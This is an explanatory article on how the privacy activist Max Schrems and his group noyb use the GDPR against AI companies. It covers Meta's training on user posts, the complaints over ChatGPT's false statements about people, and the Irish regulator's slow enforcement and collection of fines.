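# Max Schrems on data protection law as a check on AI companies

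## Who is Max Schrems, and how is the GDPR meant to work?

Max Schrems is an Austrian lawyer and privacy activist who has brought cases over the use of personal data since 2011, most famously against Facebook. He founded noyb ("none of your business"), a non-profit in Vienna, to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The GDPR has no chapter on artificial intelligence, but Schrems argues that it still binds AI companies. He says it often fails to restrain them because regulators, especially Ireland's, rarely enforce it.

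### The Facebook cases

Schrems joined Facebook in 2008. The company's Irish subsidiary sent some or all of its European users' data to servers in the United States. EU law allows such transfers, in principle, only to countries that protect the data adequately. In July 2000 the European Commission had decided that the US did so under Safe Harbour, a set of privacy principles that American companies could voluntarily adopt. After Edward Snowden's revelations about US intelligence in 2013, Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority that American law gave his data too little protection against state surveillance. The authority rejected the complaint, pointing to the Commission's decision. The dispute went to the High Court of Ireland, which asked the EU's top court whether that decision stopped a national authority from investigating.

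In its *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission's Safe Harbour decision did not prevent national authorities from examining complaints like Schrems's. They must examine them with complete independence, although only the Court can declare an EU act invalid. The Court then declared Safe Harbour invalid. The scheme bound the companies that joined it but not the US authorities, and US national security requirements overrode it wherever the two conflicted. The Commission also had not identified any US rules that limited the interference with people's rights, or any effective remedy for those affected. The Irish authority now had to examine Schrems's complaint after all.

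Facebook was by then relying on standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the recipient of the data promises to keep to European standards. Schrems revised his complaint to challenge transfers under those clauses, and the Irish authority went to court to have their validity settled. Meanwhile the Commission approved a successor to Safe Harbour called Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020) upheld the clauses but struck down Privacy Shield. The court found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the US authorities in court. It also held that the exporter must stop a transfer if the recipient cannot honour the clauses in practice, and that the data protection authority must stop it if the exporter does not.

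These were Schrems' own cases. The legal scholar Fahey points out that noyb does not appear in the transfer litigation before the Court of Justice, and that Schrems himself has relatively few cases there. He has also litigated in Austria, where he sued Facebook in 2014 for, among other things, a full copy of his data. According to noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), that case reached the Austrian Supreme Court three times and the Court of Justice twice before the Supreme Court ordered Meta (formerly Facebook) in December 2025 to hand over all his data, with the source, recipients and purpose of each item.

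### How noyb brings cases

noyb filed its first complaints, against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. Schrems has run the organisation without pay from the start. It remains small next to its opponents, with a team of about twenty and an income of roughly €1.56 million in 2025, mostly from members, donors and project grants. In late October 2026 noyb counted 890 cases in total, 408 of them pending. It puts the fines that authorities have imposed as a result of its work at €2 billion, though by its own account many of these remain uncollected while companies appeal.

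noyb gets tips from members, the public and whistleblowers, and its lawyers also look for targets themselves. They prefer practices that affect many people, ideally across a whole industry, and large companies over small ones. They want cases they are likely to win, because a lost case spends donors' money and can set back the cause. They also compare authorities and courts by cost, speed and expertise before choosing where to file. noyb brings some cases to set a standard where the law is unclear, and wants the Court of Justice or the authorities' joint board to settle the question. In others it considers the law clear and wants an authority to apply it, so it files in bulk, as with its 101 complaints about data transfers to the US.

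A complaint to a data protection authority is cheap. A lawsuit against the company usually costs more but, as noyb's *How we work* explains, avoids the procedure for cross-border complaints. Since 2024, noyb has also been able to bring collective redress actions, which are court cases to stop an unlawful practice or win damages for many people at once. In 2025 it began preparing a possible first action of this kind, against the Austrian credit agency CRIF.

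For ordinary complaints, noyb needs a person whose data are at stake. Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets that person mandate a non-profit to act for them. Article 80(2) allows member states to let organisations complain without a mandate, but neither Austria nor Belgium has done so. For some of its larger projects, noyb has therefore found complainants among its own trainees and volunteers, which has led to an accusation of abuse.

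The test case concerned a cookie banner on the website of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. The complainant was a noyb trainee, and noyb had built software that scanned websites and collected evidence. The Belgian Data Protection Authority writes in *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint* (2026) that it planned to dismiss the case because a Brussels court had already found an abuse of rights in similar noyb complaints. In the authority's view, noyb had picked the targets and then looked for someone to represent, which indirectly gave it the power to complain without a mandate from an affected person. Article 80(2) leaves national parliaments to decide whether to grant that power.

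The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), in which the national authorities sit, overruled the Belgians in May 2026. Someone abuses EU rights when they meet the formal conditions of a rule but defeat its purpose, and do so to gain an undue advantage. The Board accepted that noyb had led an organised campaign against targets chosen in advance. But it found that the trainee had validly mandated noyb, and that the complaint served the purpose of the right to complain, which is to bring an alleged infringement before an authority and end it. Nobody had shown that the trainee or noyb sought compensation or any other financial benefit. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, called the result "a model of enforcement that many businesses will find deeply troubling".

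### What the GDPR requires

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes opinions as well as facts, and public posts as well as private messages. Data with names replaced by numbers is still covered if someone could work out who the person is by means reasonably likely to be used. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must be able to prove that it complies.

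Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1):

- the person has consented;
- the use is necessary for a contract with the person;
- the law obliges the controller to use the data;
- someone's life or another vital interest depends on it;
- the controller is carrying out a public task;
- the controller, or a third party, has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override.

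Consent is an opt-in: the person must give a free, specific, informed and unambiguous "yes". Legitimate interest needs no "yes", but a controller that relies on it must pass a three-step test. First, it must name an interest that is lawful and real. Second, the use of the data must be necessary for that interest, and it is not if a less intrusive method would work about as well. Third, the controller must weigh its interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect to happen to their data. noyb gives the example of a bank's security camera. A thief would never agree to be filmed, but the bank may still have a legitimate interest in filming. The main legal dispute between Schrems and the AI companies is whether the same reasoning can cover the training of AI models.

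Article 9 gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A controller may use such data only with explicit consent or under one of a short list of other exceptions, which does not include legitimate interest.

A controller that has a legal basis for processing personal data must also meet other requirements. It must collect the data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). It must also take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong (accuracy).

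People can also exercise rights directly against the controller, which normally has one month to respond. They can demand a copy of their data, along with information on where it came from, who receives it and what it is used for (Article 15). They can have false data corrected (Article 16) and, in some situations, have data erased (Article 17). Where the controller relies on legitimate interest instead of consent, they can opt out by objecting (Article 21), and the controller must then stop processing their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that outweigh their interests.

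An authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these principles and rights. It can also order the company to change or stop what it is doing. Separately, people who have suffered harm can claim compensation in court.

### One complaint through the one-stop-shop

Each EU country has at least one independent data protection authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, so that the company does not have to answer to every authority over the same conduct. noyb's 2018 complaint against Facebook went through nearly every stage of this procedure.

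People can complain in their own country and language, and noyb filed this complaint in Austria, arguing that Facebook had forced users to consent to the use of their data. Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the complaint soon moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which became the lead authority, responsible for investigating and writing a draft decision. The Austrian authority and others whose residents were affected became "authorities concerned", with a right to see the draft and comment on it.

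The DPC circulated its draft in 2021. Authorities concerned have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, which must engage with the draft, change the outcome if followed, and show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights. The draft binds them all if nobody objects, but if somebody does, the lead authority can either revise it or refuse, and a refusal sends the dispute to the EDPB. In the Facebook case, several authorities objected and the DPC referred the dispute to the EDPB.

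The EDPB decides by a two-thirds majority within one month after the file is complete. Its chair can add a second month for complex cases. If the EDPB still hasn't decided by then, it has two more weeks to do so by simple majority. In December 2022 it held that Meta had used people's data for advertising without a valid legal basis, and that the DPC should have investigated Facebook's use of sensitive data.

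A decision of this kind binds the lead authority, which must then issue a final decision in line with it. Companies can challenge that final decision in the lead authority's national courts. If the authorities reject a complaint, the one that first received it issues the rejection, so that the complainant can appeal at home. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice. In this case, the DPC sued the EDPB before the EU's General Court, arguing that the Board had no power to order the DPC to widen an investigation. The General Court dismissed the action on 29 January 2025, and the ruling is final.

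### Why Ireland, and what other authorities can do

Many large technology companies run their European business from Ireland, so under the one-stop-shop, complaints against them go to the DPC, whichever authority received them. In March 2025, for instance, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, and the Norwegian authority forwarded it to the DPC. The same rule sends complaints to other countries when companies have their European base there. noyb's complaint against the French video game publisher Ubisoft, filed in Austria, is now with the French authority. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can proceed against it, as the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities each did when they fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI.

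Article 66 lets an authority act without waiting for the lead authority in exceptional circumstances, when it believes people's rights need urgent protection. It can immediately impose provisional measures, which apply only on its own territory and last at most three months. If it believes final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. Any authority can make the same request when the competent one has failed to act despite an urgent need.

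The basic route stays in place for now, but its details will change from April 2027, when a new EU regulation on how authorities handle cross-border cases begins to apply. The EU adopted the regulation in November 2025, and EUR-Lex published it as *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025).

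## Why does Schrems say the GDPR already binds AI companies?

Schrems argues that the GDPR already binds AI companies because it applies to personal data whatever the technology. It covers both the personal data that companies use to train AI models and the statements those models produce about real people. Like any other controller, an AI company therefore needs a legal basis, a defined purpose, and a way for people to access their data and have it corrected or erased. Schrems says that Meta has neither a proper purpose nor a legal basis for its training, and noyb says that OpenAI cannot correct what ChatGPT gets wrong about people.

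Few people dispute that the GDPR applies when AI companies train on personal data. In July 2026 the EDPB, the data protection authorities' joint board, put its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) out for consultation. The board treats scraping, the automated copying of web pages, as subject to the GDPR whenever it involves personal data. The companies mostly accept that the GDPR applies too. In *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*, the journalist David Meyer (2024) noted that the big AI companies generally claim a legitimate interest in training on people's data, which they would not need to do if the GDPR did not apply.

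It is less clear whether a finished model still holds personal data. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the DPC's request. It accepted that a model can be anonymous, but only if the likelihood of someone extracting people's data from it is insignificant. Authorities can check a company's claim that a model is anonymous rather than simply accept it.

### "AI" is not a purpose

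The GDPR requires a controller to say what it wants the data for, and Schrems argues that "AI" does not count as a purpose. In an interview with the analyst firm KuppingerCole, he said the technology could be a self-driving car, a chatbot, a credit ranking or a killer drone: "all of that can be AI, that's not defined".

noyb (2024) took this objection to authorities in eleven European countries in June of that year. Its target was a new Meta privacy policy, due to take effect on 26 June. On noyb's reading, the policy let Meta use nearly everything it had collected since 2007, public or not, for an unspecified "AI technology". That included the contents of dormant accounts, and only chats between individuals were exempt. Schrems said that the phrase set no more of a legal limit than "using your data in databases" would. noyb listed breaches of ten articles of the GDPR.

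Meta had described a narrower plan to its regulator. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, the company said in March 2024 that it planned to train its large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on public content shared by adults. Both accounts may be right, since noyb was objecting to what Meta's privacy policy permitted, which may have been more than the company planned to do.

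A company can fix this defect fairly easily. Schrems told KuppingerCole that a company must name the type of data it needs and what it needs the data for, and he gave training a language model as an example of such a use. The EDPB took a similar position in Opinion 28/2024. It required a "clear and precisely articulated" reason and ruled out hypothetical future ones, but accepted that training a conversational agent to assist users could qualify. Meyer reported that some privacy advocates take a stricter view, arguing that general-purpose models cannot pass the test because people find new uses for them long after their release.

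### Who has to act

Meta planned to use people's data unless they objected, which Schrems thinks puts the burden on the wrong side. He told KuppingerCole that passengers do not study a high-speed train's technical specifications before they board, and nobody blames them after a crash for failing to inspect it. He traced the principle back to Roman law. If your cow wanders onto the neighbour's pasture and does damage, "it's your cow, you're liable for the problem". He thinks this principle still largely applies to AI, so whoever creates a problem, or has power over it, must deal with the consequences.

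The GDPR largely supports Schrems on this point, since it requires the controller to prove that it complies. But the comparisons do not show that the controller needs consent. A railway must keep its trains safe without asking each passenger to approve the brakes, and a company could likewise be fully responsible for protecting people's data while relying on legitimate interest. Schrems therefore needs a different argument to show that Meta must ask for consent first.

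### Can Meta claim a legitimate interest?

Schrems draws on Case C-252/21, in which the Court of Justice held in July 2023 that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to show Facebook users personalised advertising. The Court reasoned that, even on a free service, users could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data in this way without their consent, so their rights overrode its interest. In the 2024 complaints, noyb argued that Meta was now claiming the same legal basis for an "even broader and more aggressive" use.

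Meta paused its plan in June 2024 and announced a new start for 27 May 2025. noyb then sent the company a formal letter demanding that it stop. Schrems asked how Meta could have a legitimate interest "to suck up all data for AI training" if the Court had refused it one in targeting users with advertising. The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), also wrote to Meta, objecting that the company had not shown that the training was necessary for its interest or that this interest outweighed users' rights.

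Schrems sometimes overstates the ruling. He told KuppingerCole that the Court had already said Meta must ask for consent, but the Court was deciding about advertising. He is extending the ruling to AI training by analogy, and the analogy is weakened by differences in how Meta uses the data. To personalise advertising, Meta builds a profile of each user and acts on it, whereas in training it feeds posts in bulk to a model that learns general patterns from them. Training looks worse than advertising if the main concern is how much data Meta takes, but it may well look milder if the concern is what Meta then does to the individual.

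The analogy is stronger on users' expectations, because someone who posted holiday photos in 2009 could hardly have foreseen a language model. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz (2025) replies that by the same reasoning, the GDPR would have made search engines illegal around 1998 because their workings were new. He also doubts that, after decades of search engines and scraping, people who post publicly can be surprised when others reuse their posts.

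noyb's alternative is that Meta should simply ask. Meta has roughly 400 million users in Europe, and noyb claims that if 10% or more agreed, Meta would have enough data to learn European languages. That would be about 40 million people. noyb offered no calculation for the 10%. Its evidence was indirect: OpenAI and the French company Mistral have no access to social media data and, by noyb's account, still outcompete Meta. Schrems took the same line against X, which had used Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. EU law requires companies "at a bare minimum" to ask users for consent, he said in a statement that Fortune (2024) reported.

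noyb also objected that Meta was limiting even the right to opt out, because it accepted objections only before training began. Once the data were in a model, noyb said, Meta would probably be unable to correct them, erase them or give people access to them. Meta also lets anyone download its Llama models, so it can hardly recall one after release.

### What the regulators and the Cologne court decided

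The EDPB did not adopt noyb's position. Its Opinion 28/2024 confirmed that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training, and left authorities to apply the three-step test case by case. A developer that scrapes the web without limiting what it collects, or without making people aware of it, may well fail the test. That failure can also count against another company that later deploys the model, and an authority can order a model deleted if it cannot be made to comply with the law. Meta nonetheless welcomed the opinion, saying that regulators had taken months to approve what the industry had proposed at the start.

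The Higher Regional Court of Cologne soon applied the test to Meta's 2025 plan. On 23 May 2025 it refused an injunction to stop the training, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sought. The law firm Freshfields summarised the judgment, with approval, in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025). The court found that Meta had a legitimate economic interest in developing generative AI and had stated it precisely. It considered the training necessary because a model needs broad and representative European data to suit European languages and cultures. This contradicts noyb's claim that a willing tenth of users would be enough, and a self-selected tenth might indeed not be representative.

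The court then weighed Meta's interest against its users' rights and found for Meta, largely because of the safeguards. Meta would use only content that adults had made public, and it removed details such as phone and credit card numbers. Users had six weeks to object or to change who could see their posts. The court found that an average user could object easily. In 2024, noyb had described a much worse objection form, in which Meta asked people for personal reasons.

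Sensitive data posed a separate problem because, under Article 9, legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing it. noyb had pointed out in 2024 that Meta itself said it could not tell such data apart from the rest. The Cologne court relied on an exception for information that people have manifestly made public themselves, such as what users write about their own health or politics on a public profile. That exception does not cover posts about other people. For those, the court drew on an earlier Court of Justice ruling about Google's search results and reasoned that the person concerned has to ask for removal, because training does not target particular individuals.

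This is a serious but limited defeat for Schrems's reading. The court applied the standards for injunction proceedings and ruled only on public posts. On private data, the law seems closer to his view. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) declared on 4 December 2026 that training models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies that had planned to train on private messages obtained through AI agents have promised the DPC not to. For other training, the DPC still reminds people of their right to opt out. Of the eleven complaints from 2024, six were lost and five were pending in late October 2026, according to noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*.

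### ChatGPT and the duty to be accurate

noyb's two complaints against OpenAI concern what a model produces about people. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, for an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. The complainant was Schrems himself, as he confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), he had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company answered that it could not. It could block the data when a prompt contained his name, but only by blocking everything else about him. He had also asked for a copy of his data, and noyb says OpenAI disclosed nothing about what data it held, where the data came from or who received it. The complaint cites the accuracy principle in Article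 5, the right of access in Article 15 and the right to correction in Article 16.

The second case involved a much graver error. A Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the number and sex of his children and his home town were correct. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). It asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model to stop such errors, and suggested a fine. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that a warning does not exempt a company from its legal duty.

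No authority has decided either complaint. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the first, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the proceedings, records that the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025. The DPC is also the lead authority for Holmen's complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026.

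The text of the GDPR alone gives noyb a good case, because a wrong birthday is inaccurate personal data and the law has no exception for guesses. The right remedy is harder to determine. Carroll and Hendrix (2024), in *Data Rights in the Age of AI*, published a conversation with the data protection lawyer Ravi Naik, who pointed out that OpenAI keeps no record of the birthday that it could correct. ChatGPT generates the answer anew each time, and the answer may change. Naik thought it unclear whether anyone can demand that a company correct outputs that do not exist yet. He also wondered whether asking for more than blocking would be disproportionate if it made AI impossible to deploy in Europe. But he allowed that perhaps deployment should be impossible if a company cannot guarantee people's rights.

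ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb replies that the false data may still be inside the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure they are gone unless OpenAI retrains it. But there may be nothing to remove, because the model may have put the story together from word patterns without ever storing it. noyb could still make the narrower argument that OpenAI processed Holmen's data when ChatGPT gave the answer, and that the answer was false.

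The EDPB's draft guidance on scraping recommends that developers use reliable sources, record the date of the data and validate the data before training. These steps do little to prevent false output, because a model trained on accurate text can still generate a wrong birthday.

### Would this make language models unlawful?

Barczentewicz thinks Schrems and noyb are in effect asking for a ban. In his notes on a *Podcast with Eric Seufert on the EU’s GDPR/AI reform package* (2025), he places them in a "prohibitionist camp" that regards the leading language models as "essentially incompatible with the GDPR" without quite calling AI illegal. Developers train these models on web pages that mention vast numbers of people, and some of those pages inevitably reveal someone's health, religion or politics. If people's expectations or the presence of sensitive data mean that developers need everyone's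 consent, they cannot lawfully train such a model, because they cannot reach everyone.

He does not think consent would work even for a company like Meta. People can withdraw consent, and developers cannot yet remove one person's data from a trained model, so fully honoring a withdrawal would mean deleting the model. He finds it odd that activists insist on consent from a company that can notify its users and let them object, yet seem to accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for scrapers, who cannot easily do either. He suspects they want to establish the rule against Meta first and extend it to everyone later.

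Schrems denies that his reading has this result. He called Meta's claim that it needs everyone's data "laughable", and he told KuppingerCole about two lawful routes. A company can anonymise the data properly, in which case the GDPR no longer applies, or it can ask for consent and give people a reason to agree. He expects that many patients would donate even very sensitive data to research on their own illness. He also described a middle course, in which a company removes names and other obvious identifiers from health data and uses the data for one specific health purpose. The data would still be personal, but he thought the balance of interests could then favour using them without consent.

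These routes answer Barczentewicz better for Meta, which can ask its users, than for a developer that scrapes the web. OpenAI cannot ask everyone whose name appears on a web page. In its 2024 complaints noyb called training on public data "already problematic" but did not explain what would make it lawful. The courts have not settled the question either. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court had not yet published its reasons when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared, so it was unclear whether the judges rejected the finding or only the penalty.

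EU legislators may settle part of the dispute first. Barczentewicz welcomes a proposed amendment to the GDPR under which some AI training would not need consent. Schrems, however, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that people's data would become "fair game for AI corporations to use".

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, said in 2024 that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". noyb had no objection to students using ChatGPT for their homework. On this view, OpenAI could keep offering the chatbot but would have to stop it from answering questions about real people until the answers were accurate.

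## Why does he say weak enforcement lets companies act first and litigate later?

Schrems told KuppingerCole that companies in Europe have "very little incentive to actually follow these laws" and face very little consequence if they don't. A company that trains a model on people's posts benefits immediately, but it pays a fine only if the lead authority investigates, decides against it and then wins in court, which can take most of a decade. A company that expects this may well launch its product first and litigate later.

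### How often authorities fine, and how much they collect

This argument draws on noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which analysed EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 and found that an average of 1.3% of the authorities' cases ended in a fine. These cases include both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, and was 0.26% in Ireland. With a 1.3% chance of a fine, even the maximum of 4% of turnover would cost a company only about 0.05% of turnover on average.

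A large company probably faces a much higher risk than that. One person's unanswered request counts as much in the statistics as an investigation of Meta, and the statistics don't include the size of the fines. France fined in only 0.10% of cases, yet in 2025 it fined Google €325 million over spam emails in Gmail. Ireland imposed more in fines than any other country, about €476 million a year. noyb objects that its two biggest cases against Meta account for almost €1.6 billion of the Irish total, and that the DPC issued those fines only after the EDPB had stepped in. It says "there's not much left" without them, but by its own figures more than €1.2 billion is left.

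Schrems also said that in every other area of law, breaches regularly lead to fines. noyb's example was Spain, where the data protection authority issued 378 fines in 2022 against 15,128 complaints, while the police and other bodies issued 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is weak because a data protection case can require weighing a company's legitimate interest, which is harder than measuring a car's speed. noyb's survey of data protection professionals is more useful. About 67% said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and about 62% said even a fine against another organisation would influence theirs. These are opinions rather than observed behaviour, but they suggest that one well-publicised fine can deter many companies.

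Most complaints to the DPC end in a settlement. By September 2023, it had concluded 1,097 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 83% of them amicably, according to DPC statistics quoted in the campaign group Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* (2026). A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but it doesn't decide whether the company's practice is lawful for everyone else. Ekō objected after the DPC asked a Norwegian to consider dropping a complaint about Meta's advertising. When the DPC finds an infringement, it often issues only a reprimand. *A Record-Breaking Year*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the DPC's 2025 report, covers fifteen final decisions. The DPC issued a reprimand wherever it found an infringement, except in the case of TikTok, which it fined €530 million.

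By February 2026 the DPC had collected €17.5 million, less than 0.5%, of the more than €4 billion in fines it had issued to large technology companies since 2020, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026). The main reason is that companies have challenged all but two of the DPC's completed investigations in court. WhatsApp, for example, was fined €225 million in 2021. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could sue the EDPB over its part in that decision, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether WhatsApp was right.

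Companies may still have to pay their unpaid fines in full, so the figure shows how late they pay, not how many will escape payment. Some do escape, at least for a time. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million fine that Amazon received in 2021 for targeted advertising. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the court largely upheld the findings against Amazon but faulted the regulator for not properly assessing fault and proportionality. The appeals therefore do more than delay payment.

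### Why the cases take so long

Companies can also litigate before the regulator makes a final decision. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook had not given him access to his data in "Hive", its data warehouse. The DPC eventually drafted preliminary findings against Meta, with proposed fines of up to €430 million, and Meta challenged the draft in court. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026), the High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026. The DPC still had to issue its final decision, eight years after the complaint.

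The DPC caused some of the delay itself. It sued the EDPB in February 2023 instead of investigating Meta's use of sensitive data as the Board had ordered, and lost almost two years later. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Schrems said that the ruling put the cases back to "square one" and that the DPC and the Irish courts would need years more to reach a final decision. The DPC was defending its independence, but its lawsuit prolonged proceedings that had already lasted more than four years.

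Helen Dixon, who led the DPC when it brought that lawsuit, blames the law. She argued in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* that the GDPR never laid down detailed procedures for cross-border cases, so the parties fought "at every single step" of the early ones. noyb blames a lack of political will. It points out that authorities' budgets rose by up to 130% between 2020 and 2024, and that the Dutch authority's rose by 62% without a significant increase in fines.

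The EU's new procedural rules, which apply from April 2027, should test Dixon's explanation. They limit investigations to 15 months, with exceptions for more complex cases, but do not shorten the appeals. Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's current commissioners, saw a "question mark" over the time limits and warned that authorities might need many more staff, according to IAPP's *Ireland's DPC commissioner says long-term effects of cross-border enforcement harmonization uncertain* (2025).

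### Meta's AI training, from complaint to decision

noyb filed its eleven complaints about Meta's AI training on 6 June 2024, twenty days before the new privacy policy was due to take effect. It asked the authorities to use their urgency powers. Meta paused the plan that month after the DPC raised concerns, which also weakened the case for urgency. In August the Austrian authority refused to act urgently, because Meta had already stopped and because, in its view, complainants have no right to demand such a procedure. It then sent the complaint to Dublin, as noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, a log of that case, shows. The Italian and Norwegian authorities forwarded theirs too.

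In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion on AI models, which it received in December. Meta then submitted a revised plan. On 23 April 2025 the DPC sent noyb a preliminary draft decision on one complaint. A draft on the Norwegian complaint followed on 20 May, according to noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. The next day the DPC published a statement listing the improvements it had obtained, but did not declare the training lawful. Meta had set 27 May as the start date and went ahead with the training that month.

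The DPC decided the first of these two complaints on 16 March 2026, 21 months after noyb filed it and almost ten months after the planned start of training. noyb lists the case as lost. Neither side appears to have published the reasons. The DPC may have found the training lawful or rejected the complaint on a narrower ground, for instance because noyb had challenged Meta's 2024 plan and Meta had since changed it. noyb's log for November 2026 shows no appeal.

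This sequence supports part of Schrems's argument. noyb had no final decision to challenge in court before the training began, and even a later victory might have little effect if Meta cannot remove people's data from a finished model. But Meta told the DPC about its plan in March 2024, waited almost a year after the DPC objected, and made changes, so it did not simply act first.

Schrems sees this kind of cooperation as part of the problem. He told KuppingerCole that the Irish regulator "basically just sees itself as a consultancy firm for Meta". In a noyb statement in May 2025, he complained that authorities "just stay silent, telling users to protect themselves", because several had only reminded people to opt out. Meta replied that noyb belonged to "a vocal minority of activist groups" trying to delay AI innovation, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights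 watchdog over user data* (2025).

### What the DPC says it achieves without fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does advise companies, and it defends the practice. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries, in which officials examine a product before the company launches it. When the DPC released the report in September, it said it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Officials read the companies' risk assessments and, in most cases, issued recommendations. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions.

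The results vary widely. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, Etsy, an online marketplace, added a link to its help centre and a mention of retention periods to its privacy policy after the DPC raised concerns about its chatbot. LinkedIn narrowed the data it would use for AI training and added safeguards for minors, according to LexisNexis (2025). Meta notified all its users, made its objection form easier to use and available in the app, gave people longer to respond, and took steps to remove identifying details from the data. It also had to report to the DPC by October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked.

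In August 2024, the DPC also used its powers of compulsion, asking the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts. The case took about a month and ended with X agreeing to suspend the practice permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

In the most recent example, the Data Protection Commission announced in December 2026 that several companies had promised not to train on private messages. The Commission was particularly concerned about people who write to someone with an AI agent, because they probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. Several companies also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information, but talks on that were continuing.

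These results complicate Schrems's argument. The DPC got the companies to change their plans before using the data, whereas a fine would have come years later and then gone to appeal. An authority that only punished might have protected fewer people in the meantime.

But the DPC has not named the companies that made the December promises, so outsiders cannot check who is bound by them. Informal supervision also sets no precedent that other companies must follow, as the Cross-Border Data Forum also stresses. And Schrems's "consultancy" remark is partly right, because good advice helps the company too. The safeguards that Meta adopted after talks with the DPC were a main reason a German court let the training go ahead.

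### The complaint that Europe is too slow for companies

Judith Arnal, an economist at two policy institutes in Brussels and Madrid, thinks the system holds back lawful products. In *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), she counts up to 46 different readings of the GDPR: one from each of the 27 member states, 16 from the German federal states, and three from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek appeared, for instance, Italy banned it while France and Spain opened investigations. She argues that large companies can afford lawyers to deal with this but start-ups cannot.

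Her main example is also Meta. The UK kept essentially the same rules after leaving the EU, and Meta paused its training plan there too. In September 2024 it announced that it would go ahead in the UK, more than eight months before it did so in the EU. Arnal credits the UK's simpler system, in which a single regulator can respond quickly. She wants the EDPB to give quick, specific and binding answers to such questions, and national authorities to apply them uniformly.

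Arnal's comparison is less clear than it looks, because she writes that the UK "swiftly determined" that Meta could train on users' public posts, but she also says the British regulator gave no approval and left Meta responsible for showing that it complied. Meta was faster in the UK because nobody made it wait for a ruling. Her count of 46 also matters less for Meta than for a company with no EU base, since the one-stop-shop gives Meta a single lead authority.

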